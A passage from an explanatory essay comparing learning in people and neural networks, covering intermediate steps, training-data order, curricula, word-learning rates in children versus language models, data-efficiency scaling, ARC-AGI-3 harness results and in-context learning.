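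*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that, without the intermediate answers, a broad class of networks needs a number of gradient steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. It also proves that a network that processes its input one item at a time can learn the task when it has those answers. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that intermediate answers can make the same difference for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Chain of thought means writing out intermediate results before the answer.

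In both cases the learner starts from examples that show the intermediate steps, and somebody has to know which intermediate results are useful. A person trying to learn the eight-input product without a teacher would be no better off than the network.

### Culture as a source of intermediate ideas

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2012) suggested in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* that people can get stuck in local minima as they learn. If the brain, like a neural network, learns through small local improvements, it can reach a state that every small change makes worse, even though much better states exist elsewhere. Bengio expects this to happen most with abstract ideas that rest on several layers of other ideas, so a person working alone would probably never reach them.

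Other people help by naming the intermediate ideas. A child who hears adults talk about half a cake, half an hour and half the class gets repeated hints that these have something in common. On Bengio's account, a population also searches for useful ideas in parallel. Different people get stuck in different places, and language lets the successful ideas spread and combine. Culture therefore stores techniques, such as how to process manioc, and also makes some ideas learnable that otherwise would not be.

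Gulcehre and Bengio tested part of this in *Knowledge Matters* (2013). They made small black-and-white images of three shapes, each made of five squares. The shapes varied in position, size and rotation, and the task was to judge whether all three were the same or one was different. Every standard method they tried, including ordinary deep networks, did no better than chance. They then trained the first part of a network to identify which shape, if any, was at each location, and a second part to use that output to judge whether the shapes matched. With a few tens of thousands of examples, this network learned the task perfectly.

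The experiment is good evidence that an intermediate idea can decide whether a network learns something at all. It supports the claim about culture much less, because the researchers already knew how to solve the task when they chose the intermediate idea. It also doesn't show whether scientists had to make their discoveries in the order they did. And the obstacle doesn't have to be a local minimum. Training on a parity stalls because the error barely changes in any direction, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

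If Bengio is right, language models benefit from the same inheritance. A large collection of text that covers calculus also covers fractions, slopes and limits, because the people who wrote it needed those ideas too. This may be why shuffling does so little harm, since the steps are present throughout training and the model can learn each one when it becomes learnable.

### Whether arranging the material helps

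A curriculum is a deliberate ordering of training material, usually from easy to hard. It might make learning faster, but it can't add steps that are missing from the material.

The best-known early evidence is in the psychologist Jeffrey Elman's *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993). Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in an artificial language resembling English, in which some sentences contained relative clauses. The network failed when it trained on the full language from the start, but succeeded when he introduced the complicated sentences gradually, or when he gave it a short memory at first and lengthened it later. Some psychologists took this as support for the idea that children learn language well partly because they can only take in a little at a time.

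Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, could not reproduce the failure. Their networks learned the full language without any special start. When they made the language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small made the networks perform worse. They thought Elman's networks may have failed because their starting weights were extremely small. That is plausible, since very small starting weights also prolong the first plateau in the two-layer network.

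Later work on image recognition reached a similar conclusion. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021) tested thousands of orderings and found that under normal conditions a random order did as well as easy-first or hard-first. Easy-first helped when training time was short or many of the labels were wrong. Networks trained without a curriculum also learned the images in a highly consistent order, so a curriculum may often impose an order that gradient descent already produces.

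Language-model pretraining might be different, because a model usually sees each passage only once. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models, most with half a billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens. They sorted the text by six measures of difficulty, including readability, variety of vocabulary and how much it could be compressed, and compared the models' average scores on eight tests.

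Most models trained in a strict easy-to-hard order were ahead of the model trained on shuffled data for roughly the first 4 billion of 10 billion tokens, but their lead then shrank. Ordering by vocabulary variety worked best, beating the shuffled model's top score by 1.8% with 17.9% fewer steps. More gradual schedules saved more steps, and one based on compressibility reached the shuffled model's top score in 39.5% fewer. Across all the experiments, Zhang and colleagues report savings of 18% to 45%, although the highest figure is for reaching 99.5% of the shuffled model's score. Using a curriculum as a warm-up before shuffled training improved final scores by up to 3.5%.

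These gains are probably somewhat inflated. In the main comparisons, the researchers trained only one model for each combination of difficulty measure and schedule, so they could not tell a gain of 1% or 2% from normal variation between runs. Picking the best of many combinations also favours lucky ones. Several curricula did no better than shuffling, and the model that trained on text from most to least predictable got worse towards the end. The researchers suspect that the least predictable text was often just badly written or garbled.

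Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models for much longer, on 300 billion tokens each. The models had between 14 million and 1 billion weights, and their training data differed only in the order of the passages. One curriculum sorted the passages by the age at which people typically learn the words in them, another by word frequency and another by variety of verbs. At the largest size, the researchers had the resources to test only the verb curriculum and a shuffled order.

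To compare the runs, they measured 14 properties of the weights at many points in training and fitted a statistical model that divided each run into phases. In the smaller models analysed this way, the phases came in the same sequence whatever the order of the text, and the curricula mainly changed how long each phase lasted. The curricula also made training steadier in the smallest models, where the gradient varied less from one batch to the next, but at 410 million weights the difference was small. Reversing the verb curriculum in a small model removed much of the curriculum's advantage in accuracy, so the direction does seem to matter.

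These curricula may not have run from easy to hard as a teacher would understand it. The passages with the lowest scores tended to contain code, structured data and specialised vocabulary. Sorting by word frequency put material from programming websites near the start and general web pages near the end. Elgaar and Amiri therefore treat their results as effects of order in general. A change in the mix of subjects could explain some of the results.

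Human judgement may be a better guide to difficulty. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) used articles that people had written in simple language. A model trained on these before everyday language predicted text, particularly simple text, better than one trained on a mixture. The reverse order made predictions worse. Adding the simple articles without ordering them made no overall difference, and curricula that adjusted difficulty to the model's assumed competence did no better than a random order. *Your Pretrained Model Tells the Difficulty Itself* (2025) instead measures difficulty by the model's own predictions.

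Linguists disagree about the order in which children acquire grammar. Researchers can test whether one proposed order makes learning easier than another by training a program on a curriculum based on each. Marcheva-Nash, Salhan and Sun (2026), in *A computational operationalisation of competing maturational theories of syntactic development*, gave a statistical program a set of grammar rules and had it estimate how often each one applies, using about 126,000 sentences that adults had spoken to children. One curriculum started with simple noun and verb phrases and added the structures needed for questions and subordinate clauses later. The rival curriculum started with interjections and added most of the structure of verb phrases last.

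The researchers also checked how well the program could divide sentences into phrases, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.806 on average with the first curriculum, 0.795 with the second, and 0.799 with every rule available from the start. The better order therefore raised the score by only 0.007 over no order at all. The second curriculum probably scored lowest because it withheld verb phrases for so long, since the program improved most when it finally got them.

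On this evidence, order matters mostly because it can save time, and mostly early in training or in small models. None of these studies found anything that a large model could learn from a curriculum but not from the same material shuffled. Developers who do order their data tend to sort it by quality. For example, Elgaar and Amiri note that OLMo 2's developers used a long general stage, then a shorter one with a larger share of high-quality text.

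### The order in which models learn language

Models trained on shuffled text learn some things before others. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied GPT-2, an early language model, at 450 points during training. They compared its predictions after pairs of similar phrases, such as "The truck hadn't astounded", which needs an object, and "The truck hadn't fallen", which does not. If the model makes the same predictions after both, it has not begun to distinguish the two kinds of verb.

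Its predictions for these two kinds of verb began to differ within the first 100 steps of training. It later distinguished verbs of giving, where "to the" is likely to introduce a person, from verbs of motion, where it is likely to introduce a place. Relative clauses such as "The person that they sold the land to" came last, at around step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give". Three runs with different random starting points produced the same sequence.

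The model also learned general categories before details. Its predictions began to differ between verbs of giving and verbs of motion about 50 steps before they began to differ between verbs within either group. This is consistent with the simple networks that learn broad patterns first. At least for a model of this kind, it also counts against the idea that a learner must store many separate examples and generalise from them only gradually.

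Jian and Manning say that the sequence matches what linguists expect in children. Theories that say complex structures can't develop until simpler ones are in place would predict this sequence. But relative clauses may come last only because they are less common. The study did not distinguish between the two explanations. One way to do so would be to train a model on text with far more relative clauses and see whether the sequence changes.

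Another study shows how misleading a sequence can be. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same type on four collections of text, one of them speech to children. They tested verb meaning by checking whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence like "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" than to the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". They tested grammar by checking whether it matched singular and plural subjects with the right form of the verb. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

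After one pass through the speech to children, the model scored almost 80% on meaning and less than 60% on grammar. Meaning came first with all four collections. When Padovani and colleagues shuffled the words within each training sentence, however, accuracy on verb meanings fell by 13 points from 92.9%. The models had been using word order to learn verb meanings well before they did well on the grammar test, so a learner can depend on a skill before it can pass a test of it.

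The order in which language models learn individual words only weakly resembles the order in which children learn them. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained small models on transcripts of speech recorded in children's homes and on invented conversations with young children. They asked whether the order in which the models learned words would improve predictions of the age at which children learn them, compared with a baseline that used each word's frequency, concreteness and part of speech.

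They judged the result by the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls when predictions fit better and rises with each added predictor. They had decided in advance that only a drop of more than 2 would count. Adding the models' learning order raised the score by 0.66. The reported interval, −2.91 to +1.51, doesn't completely exclude a useful contribution, but there is no sign of one. In a separate comparison with the vocabularies of 20 individual children, word frequency alone predicted slightly better than the models did.

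Unlike language models, children also learn words while people point at things, feed them and play with them. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, a column about the work of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, argues that babies form concepts before they learn the language for them, whereas models start with language and have to extract concepts from it. Mitchell regards concepts as mental models that let people infer causes and cope with new situations, so on this view the order could affect how well an AI model understands anything.

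The contrast is clearest for things like cups and dogs, which babies can see and touch. It is less clear for inflation or prime numbers, which most people also first encounter as words. If Bengio is right that language helps people form abstract ideas, people also learn some concepts from language. Learning things in a different order doesn't have to lead to a worse result. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, learned late a tactic that human beginners learn early, but it still became far stronger than any human player.

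### Blocked and mixed practice

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch and colleagues (2018) gave people and neural networks the same material in the same order. Volunteers saw pictures of trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness, and had to learn by trial and error which trees would grow in each of two gardens. Leafiness mattered in one garden and branchiness in the other. Some volunteers practised with one garden for a long time before moving to the other, while others switched between them at random.

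Everyone then took a test in which the gardens alternated unpredictably. People who had practised one garden at a time did better than those whose practice had been mixed, even though the test resembled mixed practice. The errors suggested that the first group had kept the two rules separate, while the mixed group had learned a blurrier rule. An ordinary deep network, by contrast, did worse when trained on one garden at a time, because it forgot the first rule while learning the second, an example of catastrophic forgetting.

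The researchers reduced the forgetting by first training the network to represent the pictures of trees, without giving it any information about the gardens. People presumably start with a similar advantage, since they have seen many trees. The volunteers who already tended to see leafiness and branchiness as separate features gained the most from practising one garden at a time.

People don't always learn better when related examples are grouped together. When no simple rule covers the examples, mixed practice tends to work better. *Human Curriculum Effects Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) found both patterns in networks. With tasks that followed simple rules, language models that received the examples in a prompt did better when related examples were grouped. Networks that had to store the examples in their weights did better when the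 examples were mixed. So a model can resemble people in this respect when it learns only from the prompt, but not when training changes its weights. The same split would make sense in people if they find simple rules with a fast system and learn everything else with a slow one.

### Starting late

The age at which people learn something can matter as well as the order. Those who begin a second language after early childhood usually find it harder and rarely become as fluent as native speakers. Young children can lose their first language if they stop hearing it, while adults mostly keep theirs. Researchers call this a critical period but disagree about its cause. The brain may become less changeable on a biological schedule, or learning a first language may itself fix the brain's connections so firmly that another is hard to learn.

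If learning alone caused critical periods, language models should have them too. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on pairs of languages and varying when training on the second began. A late start did not make the second language harder for the models to learn. When training on the first language stopped, the models lost much of it, however well they had learned it. They came closer to the human pattern only when a penalty added partway through training made their weights harder to change.

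This is evidence against the claim that any statistical learner will develop a critical period just by learning its first language. It makes the biological explanation more likely, but brains differ from language models in so many ways that something else about human learning could also be responsible.

Networks can be sensitive to timing in other circumstances. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained networks to recognise objects and blurred the pictures for the first part of training. If the blurring lasted long enough, the networks never fully caught up, even after a lot of training on sharp pictures. Turning the pictures upside down for the same period did no lasting damage. An upside-down picture still contains edges and textures that the network can use when the pictures are the right way up, but a blurred picture lacks much of that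 detail. A first language may be more like the upside-down pictures, because much of what a model learns from it is still useful for the second.

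## How much experience people and machines need

A language model learns from far more words than a person does. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

### Counting the words

Taking in 200 million words over 18 years would require about 15 hours of language a day at 2,000 words an hour, or nearly every waking hour. That is on the high side for speech alone. Transcripts of 42 young children's days suggest about 1,537 words an hour, which over 12-hour days comes to 561,000 words a month, or about 120 million in 18 years. Reading makes up some of the difference, since an hour a day at 250 words a minute adds 5.5 million words a year. Children also vary, from perhaps 100,000 words a month to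 a million.

Developers often keep the size of their training data secret, but Meta published a figure of about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares this with the about 100 million words a 13-year-old has encountered, a ratio of about 150,000 to 1. The table gives the ratio under a range of assumptions.

| Words a person has met | 10 trillion training tokens | 100 trillion training tokens |
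|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |

Tokens are shorter than words, so all four ratios are too high, perhaps by a quarter. A large model gets roughly tens of thousands to a million times as much language as a person. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, convert training sets into years of childhood at 30,000 words a day. The 9 trillion tokens used to train one small Llama model equal about 820,000 years, more than twice as long as our species has existed.

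These ratios compare how much each learner receives, which may differ from how much it needs. A large model also learns about more subjects and languages than any person knows, which accounts for some of the extra text. To find out how much a model needs to learn what a child learns, researchers have to train it on about as many words as a child receives, then test it on those same things.

### Models with a child's share of words

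In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. A child who hears 30,000 words a day would take about one year to hear 10 million and nine years to hear 100 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the latest round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants may train their models on the text up to ten times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules don't limit how much computing entrants use. The contest is therefore about getting the most out of the text.

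The main test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, like "these dogs bark" and "these dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the results of the first three contests and some related work. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and the pooled answers of 20 adults score 96%. Some studies find that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words.

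The models get fairly close on common grammar, but ten times as much text raised their scores by only five points. They do much worse on rarer constructions. English-speaking children learn to turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into "Can the boy who is singing dance?" They don't seem to consider moving the first verb instead, which would give "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Models trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat chance on questions like these, and more text didn't help. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a set of such cases.

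Many linguists have argued from these constructions that children must be born with expectations about grammar, because what they hear is too sparse to teach it. Some researchers think language models have refuted the argument. Bazin and colleagues reply that they haven't, because only models trained on far more text than a person encounters do well on all the constructions. They add that the failure of models trained on less text doesn't prove the linguists right either, since some other learner without inborn grammar might succeed.

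Knowledge of the world lags further behind. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes an entry that follows the 2026 rules. Its best model, trained on 100 million words, scored 78.2% on BLiMP but only 55.4% on a test of basic facts about the physical and social world, where guessing scores 50%. It scored 22.3% on a test of tracking objects as they move around in a text, where guessing scores 20%.

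Even these results may overstate how efficiently the models learn. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of reading, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers have argued that people can return to what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this. Evidence that the hippocampus replays experiences to the cortex gives the organisers some support, but nobody knows how many passes this replay is equivalent to. The best model on BLiMP also had unusual training material. Only about a tenth of it was speech to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text that a much larger language model wrote. The smaller model may have picked up some of the larger model's knowledge from that text.

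The kind of text seems to matter less than expected. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on as many words of Wikipedia, though in another study models trained on the more childlike text did better. Bazin and colleagues think the lack of a clear pattern suggests that children and language models learn differently.

### Children speed up

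One such difference is in how quickly children learn words. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2026) analysed records of 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, drawn from three datasets in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese. At least three times as each child grew, the parents had filled in a checklist of the words the child could say.

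Frank starts from an older idea, that every word is like a bucket and every time the child hears the word a drop falls into it. The child can say the word once the bucket is full. In earlier "pure" versions of this model all the drops were the same size. Frank lets them grow as the child gets older. The odds that a child can say a word, meaning the chance that they can divided by the chance that they can't, are then

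odds = H × exp(ξ − δ) × (t/18)^κ

where *t* is the child's age in months, δ is the difficulty of the word, ξ is how efficiently the child learns, and *H* is the number of waking hours in a month. The exponent κ (kappa) is the important part. Recordings suggest that children of this age hear words at a fairly steady rate, so age can stand in for experience. If κ is 1, the odds rise in proportion to experience and the drops stay the same size. If κ is larger, each hour of listening counts for more than the one before.

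Estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. A child with a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months has had a third more experience by 24 months. That raises the chance to 13% if κ is 1, and to 75% if κ is 11.5, the estimate for the English dataset with the most children. When Frank fitted the model with κ fixed at 1, the estimated ages at which children learn the words on the checklist ranged from 5 months to 21 years. He estimated that 99.5% of children have a κ above 1.

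Older children need far fewer examples than toddlers to learn a word. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later the same child can hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and use it the next day.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from transcripts of conversations with children, roughly the number a three-year-old has heard. For each word, he measured how its probability improved with training and converted the slope into the same units. The values clustered around 1, which means learning did not accelerate. Because these models had gone through the text repeatedly, he also trained 180 separate models on amounts from half a million words up to the full 24 million, and again found no acceleration. The children's κ was still far higher when he fitted the language models' curve to the children's data, so the gap does not come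 from using different curves for the two kinds of learner.

The models' average error on the checklist words followed a standard formula,

error = E + B / D^β

where *D* is the amount of training text, *E* is the error that no amount of text would remove, and *B* and β are constants. Frank estimated β at about 0.32. Each doubling of the text therefore removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, and this fraction stays the same however much text the model has already had. This fits the experiments with OLMo, in which longer training did not help the model gain more from a new passage.

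Frank proposes two explanations for why children speed up. Their brains mature, so they remember more and recognise words faster, which lets them get more out of each sentence. They also learn how to learn. For example, a child who knows the word "cup" and sees a cup and an unfamiliar object on the table can guess what "pass me the whisk" refers to. Frank thinks changes in the amount or order of what children hear are probably not responsible, because parents don't usually fine-tune their speech to the child's level and ordering text by age hasn't helped language models.

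The study can't separate the two explanations because it fits a curve to observations without changing how the children learn. It also relies on parents' reports of what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at speaking. Most children's records are too sparse to estimate an individual κ reliably. Frank doesn't present the model as an established mechanism.

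The size of κ also depends on the age from which experience is counted. The formula counts from birth, but babies say almost nothing for most of their first year. If useful experience began at nine months, the rise from 10% to 75% between 18 and 24 months would require a κ of only about 6.5. That is still well above 1, so the contrast with language models remains, but a κ of 10.6 to 13.3 is not a direct measure of how much better children get at learning.

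### Whether evolution did the pretraining

One objection to all these comparisons is that they count a person's experience only from birth. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model starts from random weights. Perhaps people need little data because evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining.

The size of the genome limits how much knowledge people can inherit. The genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so at two bits per letter it holds six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which allows a full byte per letter.) The brain has about 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome therefore can't specify the strength of each connection the way a file specifies a model's weights, and the files of the largest models run to terabytes. Patel thinks evolution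 is more likely to have found good settings and goals for learning, which still takes place within a lifetime.

But a small amount of information can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. In the parity task with 100 inputs, about 17 bits are enough to specify which three inputs matter, and with them gradient descent would need thousands fewer examples. A genome of 0.75 gigabytes has room for a great many such hints, about faces, objects, other people's intentions or possibly grammar. It is too small to contain what an adult knows, but it could still make the world much easier to learn about.

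Evolution also can't have prepared people specifically for recent inventions such as writing, which is about 5,000 years old, or calculus, which is a few hundred. Yet people learn both from amounts of material that would be tiny for a model. Patel makes a similar point about pretrained models. If pretraining does for them what evolution did for people, they should pick up new skills from little additional data. According to Patel, developers instead pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria, even for tasks like turning old documents into tidy Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do it once or twice.

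### What children see and touch

Words are also only a small part of what a child takes in. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has compared a child's visual input with a language model's training text in bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child's brain has received some 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which at about four bytes each come to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, somewhat less than the child's total.

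The byte count overstates how much information the child receives, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment before. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Including them would narrow the gap, but a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would still have received about a thousand to ten thousand times as much data.

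People who lack one of these sources provide a better test. People born blind receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they are as intelligent as anyone else. Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, and they too become fully capable adults. So neither sight nor a huge quantity of language is necessary. This is strong evidence that the volume of visual data doesn't explain the difference. It is weaker evidence about the senses in general, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears what happens when things fall. Only someone who lacked nearly all of this experience could show that language alone is enough. Children also choose much of their own data, as when a baby drops a spoon repeatedly to see what happens, whereas a model in pretraining receives whatever comes next in a shuffled dataset.

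### Whether larger models would need less

Larger networks learn more from the same text, so the gap might be due to size. Patel guesses that the largest models have about five trillion weights, a twentieth of the number of connections in the brain. Researchers at DeepMind published a formula in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, that makes it possible to estimate how much a larger network would help. It adds a second term to the formula for the error:

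error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, and they estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28 for general text. If developers divide their computing budget in the best way between weights and data, the first fraction is β/α, or 0.82, times the second. An infinitely large network would remove the first fraction completely. The second could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without making the total error any worse, and this allows the data to shrink by

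1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Infinitely many weights would therefore reduce the data a network needs by less than a factor of ten, while the gap between networks and people is at least a factor of tens of thousands. The formula describes the kind of networks that existed in 2022, and nobody can test it on an infinitely large one. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that size alone can close the gap. Patel concludes that human learning follows a different scaling curve.

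### When the cost of learning matters

A developer may not care how much text a model needs, since the model has to learn only once. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before writing one would never be worth training, and even then could work on only one project at a time. A model can read all of those programs, and its developers can spread the cost over billions of uses. If a model trained on 100 trillion tokens handles ten billion sessions, its training comes to 10,000 tokens per session, about the length of a long magazine article.

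This is a good answer to the criticism that training is wasteful, and AI companies' revenue suggests that it works commercially. But it depends on the data existing. There are millions of public programs, while there is very little text about a disease that appeared last week or the habits of a particular office. Robotics has the same problem. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, yet millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended physical work. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's 16 years of ordinary physical experience.

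### Learning an unfamiliar game

A test of learning should therefore use material that the training data doesn't cover. In March 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. It has 25 public games, 55 for official scoring and 55 for a competition, according to *Schema* (2026). Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways.

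The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the organisers took the median number of actions among the people who completed it on their first encounter with the game. If an AI agent takes more actions than the median, its credit is divided by the square of the ratio, so an agent that takes twice as many gets a quarter of the credit. Thinking between actions does not affect the score. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game an agent needs, which few AI benchmarks do.

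People can solve all the games in the sense that at least two of about ten testers completed each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure because its models were doing badly at the time.

The best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that passes each state of the game to the model and sends back its actions. With the standard harness, the model keeps only what it writes in its notes from one action to the next. The other harness uses OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarises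 the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record as it grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, the score rose to 38.3%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result with the standard harness.

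The 62.7% score is the one to compare with March's results, because it comes from an interface that treats all developers' models alike. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, which exaggerates how much the model itself had improved. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also objects that other developers can't use OpenAI's software. For a comparison with people, though, 99.9% is arguably the fairer number, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A test that wiped their memory between moves would test note-taking as well as learning.

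With OpenAI's harness, and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, with models playing about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. A later result on the public games fits this pattern. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that completed 143 of 183 levels. On the levels it completed, it typically took 0.77 times as many actions as people did. Its average score was only 59.4%, mostly because of the levels it never finished.

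Counting only actions favours a machine. A person who is unsure what a button does will usually press it, because that is quicker than working it out, while a model can reason for a long time before each press. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they completed. The games are also small, with fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

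Even so, AI systems no longer always need more experience than people to learn something new. Astra's result doesn't contradict Patel's complaint in June, which was about training. Before playing these games, Astra had been through an enormous amount of training, and the human testers had lived for a few decades. Astra's weights didn't change while it played, so whatever it learned about a game was in its notes and reasoning.

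## Learning from a prompt and learning after deployment

GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar games through in-context learning, in which a model uses information from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →" will normally continue with "Lima", even though the prompt doesn't state the task. If the examples paired countries with currencies instead, the same model would continue with a currency.

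### How a model with fixed weights can learn

A pocket calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before, because its circuits hold a procedure and the user supplies the numbers. A language model's weights also hold procedures. One of the most important is attention, which lets the network draw on earlier parts of the prompt as it processes each token. The network computes a score *s* for how relevant each earlier position is, then mixes information from all of them in the proportions

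share of position i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Suppose a prompt gives colours to invented words: "dax → red, wug → green, dax →". If "red" scores 4, "green" scores 0 and the other tokens don't matter, the network takes 98% of its information from "red". If the user swaps the two colours, the network retrieves "green" without any change to its weights. Induction heads do this kind of lookup. Harder tasks take many such steps, and researchers don't know in detail how models carry them out.

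Pretraining produces this ability because much of a text is predictable only from earlier parts of the same text. A novel has invented characters, a proof has its own symbols, and a program has its own variable names. The model can't have stored these in advance, so it makes smaller errors if it can learn them from the text it is processing, and gradient descent favours weights that do this. Researchers call the process metalearning, or learning to learn.

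A model stores what it learns from a prompt only as temporary numbers computed from the text, and these are gone when the conversation ends.

### Fast learning from slow training

In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, the published version of their work on practice order, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) trained small transformers on tasks from psychology experiments. In one experiment, people learned where coloured animals belong on a grid. There were five colours and five animals, and the colour determined one coordinate and the animal the other.

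People saw only nine of the 25 combinations, such as all five blue animals and the alligator in all five colours. Those nine are enough to work out the rest. The red alligator gives the coordinate for red, the blue elephant gives the coordinate for elephants, and together they locate the red elephant.

A new network with random weights could not do this from examples in a prompt. When the researchers trained it on the nine combinations, it learned those but failed on the other 16. They then trained networks on many similar tasks (12,000, according to Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning*). A network trained this way could take nine examples of a new task in its prompt and place the remaining animals almost perfectly, with no further change to its weights. Pavlick compares this to learning board games. The first takes a while, but someone who has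 learned a hundred can pick up the next one quickly.

The order of the examples affected people and networks in similar ways. When people saw one complete group before the other, 47 of 58 worked out the unseen combinations, compared with 36 of 60 when the examples were mixed. The practised networks also did better with grouped examples. When the researchers rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that a change of colour or animal altered both coordinates, learning from the prompt mostly failed. The networks then had to learn through their weights, and mixed examples again worked better.

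This match with people is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers found that the networks later did better with grouped examples because the practice tasks had also grouped them. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had no special training for the task, showed the same advantage. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that these models learned it from human writing, which tends to keep related examples together. In people, the cause could instead be the structure of the brain, such as a limited working memory, which holds a few things in mind at once.

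The study also found a trade-off between learning quickly and remembering. If a network can get the answers right by using the examples in its prompt, gradient descent has little error to correct. The weights barely change, so the network remembers little once the examples are gone. To test this, Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the network's attention to some of the examples. Blocking more examples made the network learn more slowly but later recall the answers better with no examples in its prompt.

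People show a similar pattern. When they have more to hold in working memory, they learn more slowly but remember more afterwards, and brain recordings show signs of prediction errors continuing for longer. This match is more convincing than the one for practice order, because it follows from how errors drive learning and not from the researchers' choice of practice tasks. It also means that developers couldn't make a model remember its conversations just by leaving gradient descent on, because the model would store least about the tasks it handled best with the help of its prompt.

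### Translating from one grammar book

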